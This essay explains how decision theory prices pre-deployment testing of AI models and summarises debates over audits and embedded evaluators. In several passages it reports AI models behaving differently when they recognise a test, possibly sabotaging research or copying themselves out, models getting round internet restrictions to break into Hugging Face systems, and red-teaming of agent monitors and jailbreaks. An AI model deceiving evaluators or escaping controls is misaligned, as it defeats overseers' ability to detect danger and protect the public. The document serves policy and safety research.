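# How much pre-deployment testing of AI models is worth, and where its value runs out

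## How a test result is priced before a release decision

Pre-deployment testing examines an artificial intelligence (AI) model before its developer gives outside users access to it. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots and software agents, pick up abilities during training that nobody specified beforehand, so a model's developer does not know everything it can do. Testing removes some of that ignorance, but it takes money, computing power and time. Statisticians and economists have faced the question of how much information to gather about oil wells, new drugs and flood defences. Their standard approach is to value information by how much it improves the decision that follows.

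### What a developer decides and what it can buy

A developer with a finished model can release it, release it with safeguards, or hold it back. Safeguards limit what users can do with the model, for example by filtering certain requests or giving access only to vetted customers. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) described similar options in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. They wrote that after worrying results, a developer can decide against deployment or change the deployment plan, though some models might be too dangerous even for a restricted release.

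An evaluation, or test, is any structured attempt to learn what a model can or tends to do, by observing its behaviour or its internals. Developers have three main kinds to choose from:

- A dangerous-capability evaluation measures whether a model can do something that would enable serious harm. Testers might give it a computer network to break into and score how far it gets. Shevlane and colleagues listed nine capabilities worth measuring, among them deception, weapons acquisition and the ability to spread copies of itself.
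- Red teaming is an open-ended search, by people or by other models, for ways to make a system fail or cause harm.
- An interpretability audit is an examination of a model's internal computations for signs that its behaviour does not show.

A capability evaluation produces a score, which the developer can compare with a threshold. Red teaming produces a list of failures, and a short list may mean that the model is safe or that the search was weak. An interpretability audit produces an expert's reading of patterns inside the model. To value any of these results, an analyst needs to know the test's sensitivity, which is the chance that it flags a dangerous model, and its false-alarm rate, which is the chance that it flags a safe one. Both are hard to estimate. For example, a developer can measure sensitivity only on models that it already knows to be dangerous.

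### The method

Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer set out the general scheme in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), and Raiffa later redrew it in an interview published as *The Early Statistical Years* (Fienberg 2008). It is a tree with four moves. First, the decision-maker chooses an experiment, which for an AI developer is a test of the model. One option is the null experiment, which means acting now on what one already knows. Second, chance produces a result, and the test either flags the model or doesn't. Third, the decision-maker picks an action, which here is to release the model or hold it. Fourth, chance reveals the truth, and the developer finds out what the model was really like.

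The developer has to decide whether to run a test before seeing its result. The analyst therefore considers every possible result, works out what the developer would then believe and do, and averages over the results, weighting each by its probability. Schlaifer called the distribution of these possible future beliefs "pre-posterior".

Howard (1966), in *Information Value Theory*, showed that an analyst can put a monetary value on removing or reducing any uncertainty by considering probabilities and economic stakes together. He imagined a clairvoyant who offers to reveal the truth for a fee. The highest fee worth paying is the most any real test could be worth, because no real test can do better than the clairvoyant.

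*A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) defines the three quantities below for researchers who model public health. All three start from a prior, the probability that the decision-maker gives to a state of the world before the test.

The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the gain from learning the truth before deciding. Write U(a, θ) for the payoff of action a when the truth is θ, and E for an average weighted by probability. Then

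EVPI = E[ max over a of U(a, θ) ] − max over a of E[ U(a, θ) ].

The first term lets the decision-maker choose the best action for each possible truth. The second allows only one action for all of them.

The expected value of sample information (EVSI) is the gain from seeing the result, z, of one particular imperfect test before deciding:

The expected value of sample information (EVSI) measures how much a test is expected to improve a release decision, before subtracting the cost of running it. It is calculated as EVSI = E over z of [ max over a of E[ U(a, θ) given z ] ] − max over a of E[ U(a, θ) ], where a is the decision, θ is the unknown facts that affect its outcome, z is the test result, and U is the utility of the outcome. The first term is the expected utility of making the best decision after seeing the result, averaged over the possible results. The second is the expected utility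 of the best decision without the test.

Here the action can vary with the result but not with the truth itself. The expected net benefit of sampling (ENBS) is what remains once the developer has paid:

ENBS = EVSI − the full cost of the test.

People often miss that information has value only if it might change the decision. Jackson and colleagues lay out the four cases for a choice between a new policy and the status quo. If the truth would confirm the choice already made, whichever option that was, the gain from learning it is zero.

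An engineering example in *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (Straub, Betz and colleagues, 2025) shows why the habit of studying whatever is most uncertain can mislead. An owner must choose one of three protection systems, priced at €13m, €15m and €17m, without knowing exactly how much load each can bear. The uncertainty about capacity is equally wide for all three. The middle system is the best choice, with an expected cost of €15.84m including damage. Learning the exact capacity of the cheapest system is worth €459,000, because a high enough capacity would make it the better buy. Learning the capacity of the most expensive system is worth nothing, because its price alone exceeds €15.84m and even unlimited capacity would not make it the best choice.

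### One model, one test

Take a developer with a single model and a choice between releasing and holding. If the model is safe, release gains $1bn. If it is dangerous, release loses $50bn on average. Holding yields nothing either way. The prior of danger is 1%. (The loss is severe but well short of the "extreme" risks that Shevlane and colleagues had in mind, which run to hundreds of billions of dollars, and losses on that scale bring difficulties of their own.)

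Without a test, the expected value of release is 0.99 × $1bn − 0.01 × $50bn = $990m − $500m = $490m. Not releasing is worth zero, so the better choice is to release the model untested.

A developer who knew for certain whether the model was safe would release it in the 99% of cases where it is safe and hold it in the other 1%. That plan has an expected value of $990m, compared with $490m for the best decision without that knowledge. The difference of $500m is the expected value of perfect information (EVPI), and no test of this model can be worth more.

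Now suppose the developer can buy a test with 80% sensitivity and a 5% false-alarm rate. Of 10,000 such models, 100 would be dangerous and 9,900 safe.

| Result | Dangerous | Safe | Total | Chance of danger, given the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 495 | 575 | 13.9% |
| Cleared | 20 | 9,405 | 9,425 | 0.21% |

The last column shows the updated probability of danger, which is the number of dangerous models in a row divided by the row's total. A flag raises the probability from 1% to 13.9%, and a clear result lowers it to 0.21%.

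Releasing a model breaks even when the expected loss, pL, equals the expected gain, (1 − p)B, where p is the probability that the model is unsafe, L is the loss from releasing an unsafe model and B is the gain from releasing a safe one. The break-even probability is therefore p = B/(B + L), which here is 1/51, or about 1.96%. A flagged model's probability of being unsafe is far above that and a cleared model's is far below it, so the developer holds flagged models and releases cleared ones. Holding every flagged model is right even though six in seven are safe, because releasing a flagged model has an expected value of about −$6.1bn.

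After the test, the developer releases 9,405 safe models and 20 dangerous ones. Their net value is $9,405bn − $1,000bn = $8,405bn, or $840.5m per model tested. Releasing every model untested was worth $490m per model, so the expected value of sample information (EVSI) is $350.5m per model, about 70% of what a perfect test would be worth.

There is a shorter route to the same figure. When the developer would otherwise release, and would act on the result,

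EVSI = sensitivity × pL − false-alarm rate × (1 − p)B.

The test is therefore worth 80% of $500m minus 5% of $990m, or $400m − $49.5m = $350.5m. Raising its sensitivity by one percentage point would add $5m, while lowering its false-alarm rate by one point would add $9.9m, nearly twice as much, because safe models are so much more common than dangerous ones.

### Why the prior matters so much

The ceiling has a simple formula too. If the developer's default is release, perfect information helps only when the model is dangerous, and it then saves L. Its average worth is pL. If the default is to hold, perfect information helps only when the model is safe, by freeing a gain of B, and its average worth is (1 − p)B. The default is release exactly when pL is the smaller of the two amounts, so in every case

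EVPI = the smaller of pL and (1 − p)B.

As the prior rises from zero, pL rises steeply while (1 − p)B falls slowly. They are equal at the 1.96% found above, where the developer is indifferent between releasing the model and withholding it, and the EVPI peaks at about $980m.

| Prior of danger | Default | EVPI | EVSI of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Release | $50m | $0 |
| 0.5% | Release | $250m | $150m |
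| 1% | Release | $500m | $350m |
| 1.96% | Either | $980m | $735m |
| 5% | Hold | $950m | $403m |
| 10% | Hold | $900m | $0 |

The zeros in the last column are exact. At a prior of 0.1%, a flag raises the probability of danger only to about 1.6%, which is still below the break-even line, so the developer would release anyway. At 10%, a clear result lowers the probability to 2.3%, which is still above the line, so the developer would still hold the model back. This test can change the decision only for priors between roughly 0.12% and 8.7%.

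Two developers with the same model, the same stakes and the same test can disagree about whether to run it, even if both do the arithmetic correctly, because they start with different estimates of the probability of danger. A developer who puts that probability at 1 in 1,000 should pay nothing for the test, while one who puts it at 1 in 100 should pay up to $350m. Nobody can look up the right prior for a new kind of model, so it is the least certain input and, within this range, one of the most influential.

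The EVPI is a good first screen because it is much easier to compute than the EVSI. *Expected Value of Sample Information Calculations for Risk Prediction Model Validation* (2025), a medical paper, gives zero and the EVPI as the lower and upper bounds of the EVSI. *A Pragmatic Bayesian Adaptive Trial Design Based on the Value of Information* (2026) turns the upper bound into a stopping rule for clinical trials. If perfect information would not be worth the cost of continuing the trial, a real sample would not be either, so the investigators can stop without calculating the EVSI.

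The ceiling can also mislead if it includes things that nobody could learn in time. In the protection-system example, Straub and colleagues found an EVPI of €2.3m when "perfect information" included the highest load the system would ever face, which depends on future chance. When they counted only what further study could reveal, the figure fell to €0.92m. Similarly, testing an AI model can reveal whether it could help with an attack, but little about whether a capable attacker will appear next spring. The $50bn is therefore best read as an average over such chance events, given a dangerous model, so the $500m ceiling covers only uncertainty about whether the model is dangerous.

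### The second copy

If one test is worth $350m, a second may also be worth buying. Suppose the developer can buy another copy with the same error rates, and the two err independently, so a miss by one does not make a miss by the other more likely. Real tests of the same model often miss the same things, which makes a second test worth less. Per 10,000 models, the two independent tests would give these results:

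| Results | Dangerous | Safe | Chance of danger | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 64 | 25 | 72% | Hold |
| One flags | 32 | 940 | 3.3% | Hold |
| Neither flags | 4 | 8,935 | 0.045% | Release |

The developer now releases the model only if it passes both copies of the test. That plan is worth $873.5m, so the EVSI of the pair is $383.5m. The second copy adds about $33m, less than a tenth of what the first added.

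The second copy of the test can change the decision only for models that the first copy cleared. If the first copy flags a model and the second clears it, the chance of danger is still 3.3%, which is above the break-even point, so the developer holds the model back. Of the 20 dangerous models that the first copy cleared, the second catches 16, which is worth $80m per model tested. It also stops about 470 of the safe models that the first copy cleared, which costs $47m.

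More copies bring the total closer to the ceiling, but not smoothly.

| Copies | Release when | EVSI | Added by the last copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It clears the model | $350.5m | $350.5m |
| 2 | Both clear it | $383.5m | $33.0m |
| 3 | At most one flags it | $440.8m | $57.3m |
| 4 | At most one flags it | $472.5m | $31.7m |
| 5 | At most one flags it | $474.3m | $1.8m |

Straub and colleagues plot the same approach to a ceiling for their protection systems, where extra load measurements raise the total value, but never above the value of knowing the measured quantity perfectly. Here, oddly, the third copy of the test adds more than the second, because it breaks ties. With two copies, a single flag is enough for the developer to hold a model, and nearly all the models held on just one flag are safe. A third result lets the developer release most of them. It matters only when the first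 two disagree, which happens about 10% of the time, so a developer who runs the tests one at a time would seldom have to pay for it.

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* why the value of additional signals follows no simple rule of steady decline. They define the marginal value of a second signal as the value of the two together minus the value of the first alone. They prove that the ratio of this marginal value to the second signal's stand-alone value can be any number from zero upwards. The ratio is near zero when the two signals repeat the same evidence, and high when only the two together would change the decision. In their example of a rare disease, neither the doctor's observations nor the AI's reading is enough to justify treatment, but both together are.

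The first copy is worth buying at any full cost below $350m, and a second at any cost below $33m if it is the last. A second copy can be worth buying at a higher cost if a third follows. At $40m a copy, a developer who looked only one purchase ahead would stop after the first, with an ENBS of $310.5m, but buying three at once would give an ENBS of $320.8m. After two copies, the EVPI is only $116.5m, which is the most that all further tests of this model combined could be worth, however many the developer buys and however good they are.

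### When the developer can add safeguards

The example has so far left out the middle option, release with safeguards, which can greatly change the price of a test. Suppose the safeguards keep 90% of the gain from a safe model and remove 90% of the loss from a dangerous one. Releasing the model untested with these safeguards is worth 0.99 × $0.9bn − 0.01 × $5bn, or $841m. That is slightly more than the $840.5m the developer could expect from testing first and then choosing between full release and holding the model back.

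Perfect information is now worth only $149m, because the default of guarded release is already so good. The value of the 80%-sensitive test falls from $350m to about $4m. The developer would still choose full release after a clear result and guarded release after a flag, but this gains little over guarding every release. Good safeguards therefore reduce how much it is worth spending on tests. This comparison assumes that the safeguards stop 90% of the harm, which a developer would normally need other kinds of tests to check.

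### Can a free test do harm?

The EVSI was not negative in any of these calculations, and this holds in general: a free test is at least as good as no test for a lone, rational decision-maker. This follows from a theorem the statistician David Blackwell proved in 1951. One experiment is at least as useful as another for every decision-maker and every decision problem exactly when the second is a "garbling" of the first, meaning that one could imitate the second by adding random noise to the first's results. Having no test is equivalent to having a test with no information, which is a garbling of every test.

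The philosophers' version of the result is named after I. J. Good, who published a short proof in 1967. Frank Ramsey had earlier written down the idea in an unpublished note, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds another early form of the argument in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, explain the proof with an analogy to taxes. A government wants the tax system that gives its citizens the highest total income. It can impose one system on the whole country or pick the best system for each state. Picking state by state cannot lower the total, because each state's income is at least as high as it would be under the national system. Each possible test result corresponds to a state. A developer who waits for the result can pick the best action for that result, while one who does not wait has to pick a single action for all of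 them.

The proof depends on two assumptions that matter for AI. One is that making the observation does not change anything that affects whether the later action succeeds. A seismic survey meets this condition because it does not move the oil, but a model that can recognise a test and behave differently during it may not. The word "lone" matters for the same reason, since rivals or regulators who learn of a result may also react to it, and their reactions can leave the developer worse off than if it had never run the test.

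The other assumption is that the decision-maker reads the result correctly. Ahmed and Salow show how demanding this can be. In their example, someone is about to glance at an unmarked clock whose single hand can point in 60 directions, and can judge its position only to within one place. They can bet that the position is odd or that it is even, and each bet costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if it wins. Before looking, both are bad bets, so it is sensible to decline. Suppose the hand is at 53. A glance narrows it down to 52, 53 or 54, and two of those are even, so "even" now seems a good bet, but it loses. The same happens at every position, so a free look leads to a certain loss of 60 cents.

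The problem arises when an observer has evidence but cannot identify exactly what it is. Ahmed and Salow acknowledge that not all philosophers accept this description of the clock. In any case, a scored pass or fail avoids the problem because the developer knows exactly which result it got, but an auditor's impression of a pattern inside a model may not avoid it.

Ordinary misreading of a test result is the more practical worry. In the running example, when the prior is 10%, the developer should hold the model whatever the test shows. A developer who treats a clear result as proof of safety will release it instead, at an expected loss of $145m compared with never having tested. Amin and colleagues derive a similar result, in which extra information leaves people worse off because they treat two overlapping sources as independent and count the shared evidence twice. They also cite experiments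 in which AI predictions made radiologists' diagnoses worse in some conditions.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, apply this approach to explanations of model behaviour, including those that researchers obtain from a model's internal computations. They first compute the most an ideal reasoner could gain from an explanation on a specified decision, much as the expected value of sample information (EVSI) does for a test result. Then they measure how much real people gain from the same explanation. The gap can be wide. They cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, in which adding an explanation did not significantly improve the decisions.

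## Three views of how much testing is worth

The method above calculates what a test is worth from a prior, a loss and two error rates. Nobody has measured these inputs well for frontier models (those close to the most capable that exist), so people who accept the same arithmetic still disagree about how much testing to do. Some want far more testing, because tests cost little compared with the harm they could prevent. Others would first make sure that somebody acts on the results. A third group thinks that testing just before release comes too late and that a pass proves too little.

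### Testing is cheap against the stakes

Shevlane and colleagues made this case early. They wanted model evaluation to do the same job for AI that existing assessment tools do for regulators of food, drugs, airliners and cars. In 2023, very few tests looked for dangers on the scale they had in mind. They asked developers to pay for research on these tests and to open their models to outside researchers. They also asked governments to require external audits of highly capable models, and suggested that regulators or the industry could set a minimum testing period before release.

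In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) base their argument on the value of information. They argue that information about future dangers is worth a lot because large budgets are going into more capable models, yet very little money goes into finding it. They don't say how much developers should spend. They treat danger as a single scale that AI moves up over time, with tests of varying quality spread along it. In one illustration with fairly weak tests, the chance of never noticing that a model had crossed the danger threshold rose from just under 10% to about 40% when the tests were thinned out a little way above it.

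Delay makes the problem more expensive to fix. A developer who starts late must build the same tests in less time and has a shorter record to help guess where the next danger will appear. But Bova and colleagues assume in their model that tests never raise false alarms. In the running example, false alarms reduce the test's value by $49.5m.

Much of the case for outside testing depends on who would bear the loss. Suppose the developer in the running example would bear only a tenth of the $50bn loss, and the public the rest. The developer's break-even probability of danger rises from 1.96% to 16.7%. A flag raises the probability of danger only to 13.9%, so the developer would release even flagged models. The test is therefore worth nothing to the developer, which decides whether to run it, even though it is worth $350m to society as a whole.

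In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) see self-testing as weak both because of this conflict of interest and because a company's own staff cannot foresee every risk. They propose that independent auditors use confidential information to check companies' safety and security claims and judge their practices against agreed standards. As evidence that outsiders find problems, they cite testing by British and American government institutes, which uncovered safety flaws that developers fixed before release.

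Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels. At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, though nobody can yet carry out audits at the top two levels. Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest level as a baseline for frontier AI and the next one up as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They accept that audits cost more at higher levels, and that careful companies would be at a disadvantage if only they paid for them.

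An audit can also inform decisions by people other than the developer. Customers could rely on it instead of each investigating the model before buying, and insurers could use it to price policies. The $350m in the running example includes only the value for the release decision, so it understates the value of a credible public result.

Outside testers seldom get what such an audit would need. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that they often have limited access to the model, limited information and little time. One remedy is an embedded assessment, in which independent evaluators work inside the company with access like that of its employees. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, describe the first trials:

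- In March 2026, one staff member of METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. The exercise exposed several vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not known about.
- In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident involving its internal agents. They could not query the model involved, and there was so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

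The March trial is good evidence for the view that testing takes little effort for what it finds, since one person working for three weeks found several unknown holes in a safety system. But it is only one case, and it tested a company's monitoring rather than a model awaiting release.

In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host embedded evaluators. More than 100 people then signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to control what they publish, to be protected from retaliation, and to accept no payment that depends on their findings. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a pilot in which six people will work inside OpenAI for four months, studying models during training, testing and internal use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*,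 welcomed the agreements OpenAI signed with four assessors in November, but argued that they fall short of the employee-level access its chief executive had pledged.

### A test is worth only the decisions it changes

The developer in the running example holds every flagged model. If it held only half of them, the test would be worth $175m instead of $350m. A second, independent copy of the test would then add $16.5m, while getting the developer to act on every flag would add $175m. This is why some people would work on the decision to hold flagged models before paying for more tests.

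*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) sets out a procedure for designing a test. The designer first asks who will use the result and what they will decide with it. The designer then works out who might do harm, how they might do it, and which of the model's abilities would make a critical difference to them. Finally, the designer sets a threshold, the level at which such an ability becomes dangerous.

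In their worked example, a decision-maker must choose whether to allow the deployment of an AI system that might help software developers with no security training attack critical infrastructure. The decision-maker cares only about attacks by insiders, who already know the target. In the terms of the previous section, a test of whether the system can scout a target from outside would therefore have an EVSI of zero for this decision, however well designed it was. The decision-maker should instead test whether the system can write code that moves from one computer to another within the network. The system crosses the threshold if its code can do this with a high chance of escaping standard security software.

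Gekker and colleagues also show how easily a test can measure the wrong thing. Suppose testers give a model a program with a security hole to see whether it can discover such holes. A model trained on data that included the hole can answer from memory, and one with internet access can look the answer up. But if the testers cut off the internet, the test no longer resembles a real attack, since real attackers are online.

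They want experts to agree on the threshold while they design the test, because disputes do far more damage once the results are in and a release date may depend on the answer. They also consider the harm from errors in both directions. A missed danger can lead to a harmful release, while an overly strict test restricts useful models and may lose testers the trust they need when a real danger appears.

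Others also connect tests to decisions. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) describes evaluation as "not merely diagnostic but decisional", with results that lead to deployment, rollback or escalation. After the companies promised access in September, Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asked how to ensure that the results are useful. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research, which does this work itself, warns that embedded evaluators may achieve little if companies give their findings little weight.

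Torchbearer Community's *evaluating ai capabilities* summarises a blunter version by the group's co-founder, Gabriel Alfour. He argues that even a perfectly trustworthy warning matters only if someone has a duty to act on it, and that no meaningful regulation would yet halt a model because of a test result. Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) examines how companies have responded without such a duty.

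None of these writers proposes a budget, but their views imply that a developer should decide what would count as a bad result, and who must respond to it, before paying for a test.

Binding rules also have a drawback. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes the experience of Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for what it must do when a model crosses certain thresholds. Karnofsky said the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Anthropic dropped the binding commitments in version 3.0.

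Pressure of this kind lowers a test's sensitivity, because people who dread a flag will look less hard for one. A duty to respond can still be worthwhile if it makes developers act on enough additional flags. If it made the developer in the running example act on every flag instead of half of them, it would be worth having as long as sensitivity stayed above about 45%, well below the original 80%. Nobody knows how much the pressure at Anthropic changed the actual sensitivity.

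### A test at release comes late, and a pass proves little

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, argues that a test shortly before release does little about some of the dangers of a powerful AI model. Carmakers crash-test their cars before selling them because the main danger is to the people who will use them, but a powerful AI model can do harm before it is released. Thieves may steal it, or employees may misuse it. It may also pursue goals nobody intended, for instance by sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company's computers, and this could begin during training.

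METR added that training is harder to undo than release. A company can withdraw a model from public use, but as long as it keeps the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), someone may steal them. METR therefore wanted developers to forecast a model's abilities before training it, and to test the model before widespread internal use at the latest. It also called for stronger security, monitoring of internal use, and public rules on how a company decides to proceed.

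A later incident supports the point about timing. During internal testing in 2026, OpenAI models got round restrictions on their internet access and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR and Redwood Research went to OpenAI to investigate. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) concludes that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

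The running example assumes that a model does no harm while the developer holds it back. Suppose instead that a fifth of the $50bn loss from a dangerous model occurs before release, through theft or internal use. Holding the model back would avert only $40bn, and the value of the test would fall from $350m to about $270m. No test at release, however accurate, could prevent the $100m of expected loss per model that occurs before then.

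Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, are more concerned with what a pass means. A model that completes a hacking task can do at least that much, but when a model fails, evaluators know only that they did not get it to succeed. For example, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the software flaws of a certain type in one set of tests. Other researchers then gave the same model better tools and instructions, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

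Barnett and Thiergart say that passing a test could, in principle, rule out misuse if evaluators were better than every likely attacker at drawing out a model's abilities. Evaluators might be better at this than amateurs, but it is doubtful that they are better than a hostile state, and they lose their advantage if the weights leak and attackers can work on the model as freely as they did. Many developers also count on a weaker form of a dangerous ability appearing first as a warning. Barnett and Thiergart reply that the two forms may appear together, or that the time between them may be shorter than the time between two tests.

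Their argument is a strong reason not to rely on a pass, but a weaker reason not to run the test. Suppose the test in the running example has a sensitivity of 30% instead of 80%. A pass then lowers the probability of danger only from 1% to 0.74%, which is hardly reassuring. Yet the test is still worth about $100m, because it flags three in ten dangerous models and the developer holds them back. The test can do harm when someone treats a pass as proof of safety and drops a safeguard because of it.

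In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) would put the burden of proof on developers. Above some level of risk or capability, a developer would have to justify high confidence that a system is safe, and failing to find problems would not be enough. They note that testers studied ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release.

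They accept that testing can sometimes support a numerical estimate of the failure rate. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without its test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. But the estimate holds only while conditions stay the same, and other drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they get used to them.

To get stronger guarantees, Dalrymple and colleagues propose three components:

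- a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings
- a safety specification, which defines the effects that are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification, or a limit on the probability that it does not

Proponents of formal safety guarantees draw an analogy with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory later cut failures to less than 0.4% per decade. However, they acknowledge that terms such as "harm" are hard to define formally. In 2024 their proposal was a research programme, and developers deciding whether to release a model could not obtain such a guarantee.

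Their burden of proof matters most to someone who already thinks danger fairly likely. In the running example, someone with a prior of 10% would hold by default and gain nothing from this test, even if they believe in testing generally.

### Where the views meet

Most of the critics still want developers to test. METR called testing before release "likely a necessary measure" and did not want companies to stop. It argued that they neglected the alternatives, where extra effort would do more good. Barnett and Thiergart recommend audits by third parties with the same access as the developer's own staff. They also want companies to commit to halting development if a model crosses a red line, and to set those lines low because tests miss things. This second recommendation is close to the demand for thresholds and duties to respond. Dalrymple and colleagues agree that testing finds real failures,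 which developers can fix.

Advocates of testing do not think it is enough. Shevlane and colleagues called evaluation necessary but not sufficient, and warned that too much faith in results could lead companies to release risky models. They also suggested tests during training and before internal use, well before METR urged the same. One of their co-authors, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* and *Frontier AI Auditing*. The signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum letter say that embedded evaluation complements other oversight and cannot meet every need.

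The embedded assessments that Charnock and colleagues recommend reflect much of this common ground. Evaluators would continuously assess how a company monitors its internal agents, how it limits what those agents can do, and whether its models have goals their developers did not intend. This addresses harm that comes before release. Evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every quarter, and a named senior employee would be accountable for the company's response. The company would publish which recommendations it would adopt, and serious unresolved concerns would go to its board. These requirements would make findings harder to ignore, but would not oblige the company to stop.

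Even with better access, it is unclear what evaluators can measure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "auditing" and "verifying" is premature, because no settled method exists for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control, and companies do not make standardised safety claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. If Cotra is right, the first embedded evaluators will be more useful for developing methods and publishing evidence than for deciding whether a model is safe.

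### The factual questions that divide them

The remaining disagreement is mostly about facts, and each of the questions below affects how much a developer should spend on testing before release.

| Question | Answer that favours more testing before release | Answer that favours spending elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| How often does a bad result change a decision? | Usually | Seldom, so a duty to respond would gain more |
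| How likely and how large are the worst losses? | Large enough that a flag would stop a release, and unlikely enough that a pass would permit one | So small, or so likely, that no result would change the decision |
| Do different tests miss the same dangers? | Seldom, so each new test catches more | Often, so another test adds little |
| Do models behave differently when they recognise a test? | Seldom, or evaluators can detect it | Often, and evaluators cannot tell |
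| How much harm comes before release? | Little | Much, so earlier tests and security matter more |
| What does testing cost, including delay and accidents? | Little compared with the losses it prevents | Enough to cancel much of the gain |
| How much can a developer learn, and undo, after release? | Little | Much, so a limited release can replace some tests |

Apollo Research (2026) accepts that a deceptive model which recognises a test could look harmless and then behave differently in use. It proposes giving evaluators deeper access, including to the model's internals. Barnett and Thiergart instead treat the same possibility as a reason not to make tests the main basis for safety. Which view is right depends largely on how well deeper access would restore tests' ability to detect such models, which researchers can investigate.

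These weaknesses also compound. If the developer in the running example acts on only half of its flags, the test is worth $175m. If the test's sensitivity is 40% instead of 80%, it is worth about $150m. If both are true, it is worth $75m, and still worth buying if it costs less than that. But adding a second, independent copy would add only about $36m, while acting on every flag would add $75m and raising sensitivity back to 80% would add $100m.

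## Whether findings change what is done

A developer can run an accurate test, read the result correctly and release the model anyway. The response probability is the chance that an adverse finding leads to a changed decision. If the developer ignores flags at random, the value of a test is

response probability × EVSI.

At a response probability of 14%, the $350m test in the running example is worth about $49m. A perfect test would be worth 14% of $500m, or $70m, so removing every error would add $21m. Raising the response probability to 20% would add the same amount.

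The formula assumes that the flags a developer ignores are no different from those it acts on. Of the 575 flagged models in every 10,000, only 80 (about 14%) are dangerous. If a developer investigated every flag and held exactly those 80, it would gain $400m per model tested, more than if it held all 575. If it instead held 80 safe models because they were the cheapest to delay, it would lose $8m. A low response probability is therefore a problem mainly when the ignored findings are serious.

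### What companies did with outside findings

In the Belfer Center study of November 2026, Stephen Casper and three co-authors looked for responses to serious findings. They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. From these they drew 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. They kept 211 that were adverse, rested on empirical evidence, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and described something that could pose a credible hazard under the developers' own published safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk.

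They then looked for a specific and proportionate response to each of the 179. A response counted only if the company publicly documented a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. They found no such response for 154 findings, or 86%. The other 25 are the 14% cited above. The researchers also documented some uptake in government policy for 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

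Because the study judges danger by the companies' own frameworks, a company cannot easily dismiss the findings as things it never considered hazardous. But the study counts a company as not having responded if it fixes a flaw quietly or announces the fix without saying what prompted it. A company can have a good reason to stay silent, since describing a repaired weakness may help attackers find similar ones. Casper and colleagues therefore conclude only that there is limited public evidence that developers consistently respond in a way that outsiders can attribute and verify.

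The study also covers only third parties, which leaves out most testing. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces the 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards (the reports that developers publish about a new model and its tests) and finds that 68% were internal. A company's own testers can report to the people who decide on a release before they decide, whereas an academic paper may appear months afterwards. The response probability for internal findings could be much higher than 14%, but nobody has published a comparable count.

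If companies had privately acted on half of the 154 findings, the response probability would be 57% and the test would be worth about $200m. The gap between $49m and $200m comes entirely from not knowing what companies did in private.

A documented response to a finding can also be worth less than it appears when outside testers cannot verify it. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes a problem with the safeguards on an OpenAI model. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem and that its own red teaming confirmed the launch version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards to get help with hacking). The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, could not properly run the tests needed to check these claims.

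### Inside one evaluation programme

A company's internal records can show what public documents miss. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) studied Zara, an AI agent that interviews job applicants by voice and video for the recruitment firm micro1. From March to August 2026, reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews in 14 batches, about one batch a fortnight. Over those five months, the firm changed the agent in public use only three times, on 12 April, 16 July and 29 July.

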